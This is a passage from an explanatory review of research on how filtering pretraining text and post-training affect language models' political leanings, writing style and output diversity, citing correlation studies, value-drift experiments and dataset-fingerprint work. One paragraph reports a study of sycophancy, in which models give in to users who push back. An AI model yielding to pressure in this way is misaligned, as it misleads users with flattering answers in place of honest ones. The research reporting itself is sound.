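A collection with 300 documents for a policy and 100 against it would score (300 − 100) ÷ 400 = 0.5. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, including one that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model 2,160 times, varying the wording and instructions, and averaged the answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

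Across the eight issues, the models' scores and those of their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. The highest was 0.96, for OLMo 3 after the first stage of post-training. The lowest was 0.66, for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. The Pythia correlation wasn't statistically significant.

### Why the correlation doesn't show cause

Each correlation is calculated from only eight pairs of numbers. For Falcon 2, the correlation was also 0.88, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.98.

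A bigger problem is that the collections resemble one another. The average correlation between the stances of the four pretraining collections was 0.96, so a model that matches its own training data will also match data its developers never used. If A correlates with B, and B with C, the correlation between A and C can't fall below a certain value:

lowest possible r(A, C) = r(A, B) × r(B, C) − √((1 − r(A, B)²) × (1 − r(B, C)²))

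Let A be Falcon 2, B its training collection RefinedWeb, and C Dolma 3. With r(A, B) = 0.88 and the average of 0.96 used for r(B, C), the lowest possible value of r(A, C) is 0.845 − 0.133 = 0.71. So Falcon 2 would correlate strongly with Dolma 3 even though it wasn't trained on Dolma 3.

A shared culture could also have shaped both the data and the models. The people who write web pages and example answers, and the developers who choose between those answers, all belong to roughly the same culture, and any of them could have moved a model's opinions in the same direction as its pretraining text. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model, and suggest testing this by modifying the data.

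Even so, the data probably has some influence, given what happened when Elbouanani and colleagues changed the text. But a builder can't use the correlation to predict how far a model's opinions would move if a filter changed the left-to-right ratio from, say, 1.8 to 2.5.

### Did stricter filtering change the political lean?

The comparison between Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 is the most relevant to quality filters. OLMo 3's developers used 90% of their pretraining computation on Dolma 3, a broad collection of mostly web text, and the last 10% on Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more heavily filtered. Left-leaning documents made up 64% of the political documents in Dolma 3 and 62% in Dolmino 3 (left-to-right ratios of 1.77 and 1.66). The difference is tiny, though probably real given the large samples. The share of documents with any political lean fell more noticeably, from 6.0% to 4.9%.

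This suggests that developers can filter text quite strictly without changing its overall lean much. But besides being filtered, Dolmino 3 has a very different mix of sources from Dolma 3. Left-leaning news outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 but only 0.10% of Dolmino 3, yet the overall ratio stayed almost the same. The filter might have shifted the lean one way and the change of sources shifted it back.

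Ceron and colleagues also argue from the correlation of 0.96 that filtering has only a limited effect on political content. Correlation is a poor test of this because it doesn't measure the size of the stances. If a filter doubled a collection's score on every issue, from 0.2 to 0.4 on one and from −0.3 to −0.6 on another, the correlation between old and new scores would be 1. Ceron and colleagues did find differences in size on liberal economic policy, where the stances of the two least curated collections, The Pile and RefinedWeb, differed from those of OLMo 3's collections by a factor of about two.

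The ratio also can't show whether the reasons changed. The researchers sorted samples of political documents into 60 topics and found that Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 covered very similar topics. That is mildly reassuring, but a topic such as gun laws includes many issues. A filter could remove every document about the link between guns and suicide, and gun laws could still appear as a topic.

### Supreme Court cases, training data and public opinion

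*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' answers with both public opinion and the models' training data. In a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, at least 1,500 Americans per case said whether they agreed with the decision. Eight language models answered the same questions 30 times each. The researchers then searched five pretraining collections for documents about each case, and Llama 3 rated each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5.

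Only two of the models, both early versions of OLMo, were definitely trained on the exact collection in the study, the original Dolma. Their answers correlated with the stance of its documents at 0.57 and 0.63, and had no significant correlation with public opinion. A correlation of 0.63 means that the documents' stance accounts for about 40% of the variation in that model's answers across cases.

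One of the cases, *Baze v. Rees*, upheld execution by lethal injection. In the survey, 79% of respondents agreed with that decision, as did 71% of Democrats. The Dolma documents averaged 2.25, on the side against the decision. People who write about capital punishment online evidently have different views from the public, so a model can learn a minority position even from an unfiltered collection.

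The study has the same weakness as the later one. GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with Dolma, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data. Six of the eight models correlated with the same three collections, whichever data their developers had used. BLOOMZ, one of the other two, didn't correlate significantly even with the collections closest to its own training data, perhaps because it was also trained on many other languages. Xu and colleagues relied on correlations partly because repeating pretraining with different data is so expensive.

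### How post-training can change an assistant's opinions

A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other (preference optimization). OLMo 3's example answers take up 3 gigabytes, compared with about 4,000 for Dolma 3. A smaller share of their text is political, but that political text is much more one-sided than Dolma 3's.

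A filter can do more damage to the example answers than to the Dolma 3 sample. The sample of example answers contained 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones. If a filter removed 200 of the right-leaning documents, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would rise from about 6.3 to 10.2. Removing 200 right-leaning documents from the Dolma 3 sample would raise its ratio only from 1.77 to 1.81. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences? (2026)* reports that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion in the corpus, which would make a lopsided selection even more harmful.

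In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' opinions throughout post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They trained copies of the same pretrained models on two popular sets of example answers. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a small Llama 3 model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share hardly changed, but the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

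The changes matched the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive, though neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions. A developer who carefully balanced the pretraining text could still produce an evasive or opinionated assistant, depending on which dataset they trained it on next.

According to Bhatia and colleagues, preference optimization usually had less effect because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to take the same side and differ in tone or length. Their figures include some fairly large exceptions. With one standard dataset, support on climate change rose by 20 points under one training method and 27 under another, but by only 1 under a third. The method mattered even more when the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. With the same data, one method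 raised support for immigration by 53 points and another left it unchanged.

These experiments didn't vary the pretraining text, so they don't rule out its influence. In Ceron and colleagues' study, the pretrained version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, but more weakly. Its correlation with the data was 0.91 or 0.92 before post-training and between 0.93 and 0.96 afterwards. Plausibly, pretraining gives a model some tendency on most issues, and post-training determines how strongly it expresses that tendency, or whether it gives an opinion at all.

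How much of the pretrained model remains probably depends on the kind of post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models (2026)* examines which questions make a model give in when a user pushes back. Models built from the same pretrained model gave in on different questions after different post-training, and the pretrained model was the worst predictor of the final pattern. It was a much better predictor for five models that skipped training on example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning (training by reward), accounting for between 33% and 94% of the pattern. The study covers resistance to pressure, so its figures may not apply to opinions in general.

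### Does a model pick up the style of filtered text?

There is better evidence that filtering affects how a model writes. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied seven pretraining collections that different teams had made from the same web archive, Common Crawl. They trained a small classifier to identify which collection a passage came from. Among three collections filtered in very similar ways, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the choice was between two of these, C4 and FineWeb, its accuracy was 88%, while two machine learning researchers were right 63% of the time.

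The researchers then generated text with three models, each pretrained on a different collection. A classifier trained only on the original collections matched 89.2% of the generated passages to the collection their model was pretrained on, close to its 89.8% accuracy on original passages. So the models reproduced the differences between collections that the classifier had learned to detect.

Most of this trace survived post-training. The classifier was tested on two of the collections, RefinedWeb and DCLM, where guessing would have been right half the time. It was right on 99.0% of the original passages, 97.4% of those from the pretrained models and 89.1% of those from versions also trained on example answers. Post-training did hide part of the trace, raising the error rate from 2.6% to 10.9%. The researchers generated the models' passages from a single token rather than a question, so the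 trace might be weaker in an assistant's ordinary replies.

These percentages measure how recognisable the text is, which depends only partly on style. The program that extracted DCLM's text often put a blank line between sentences, which makes its passages easy to recognise but has nothing to do with their quality. When Mansour and Heckel removed the formatting from C4 and FineWeb, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. Using word counts alone gave an accuracy of 63%. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from subject matter, since one of the seven collections, FineWeb-Edu, consists mostly of educational and scientific pages.

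Nobody appears to have measured whether quality filtering makes a model more formal, or less likely to write in a dialect. Deas and colleagues found that most web filters give lower scores to documents in African American Language, so the filtered training text will probably contain less of the dialect. We can't infer from this how much the filtering changes a model's own writing, or its ability to answer someone who uses the dialect.

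*Register Always Matters (2025)* describes models trained on only one kind of text, such as news, instructions or opinion pieces. Opinion writing, which included reviews and blogs, was very useful for benchmark scores, while news did poorly. The study didn't examine how the models wrote, although the same models could have been used to test whether one trained on opinion pieces argues differently from one trained on news.

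Variety of phrasing depends heavily on post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training? (2026)* compares models at successive stages. On a set of school maths problems, one model kept only 36% of the variety it had after pretraining once it had learned from example answers. Another model generally lost variety later, during preference optimization, but on these maths problems reinforcement learning removed 37% of the variety it had after pretraining. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning typically kept 94%.

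Maths solutions are a poor stand-in for political arguments, since some of the lost variety may be wrong answers. But losses this large could easily hide the effect of a pretraining filter. If a strict filter cut the variety of a model's arguments by 10% and post-training then removed half of what was left, the finished assistant would have 45% of the original variety, compared with 50% for an unfiltered one. Researchers would also have to test the models before post-training to see how much the filter had removed.
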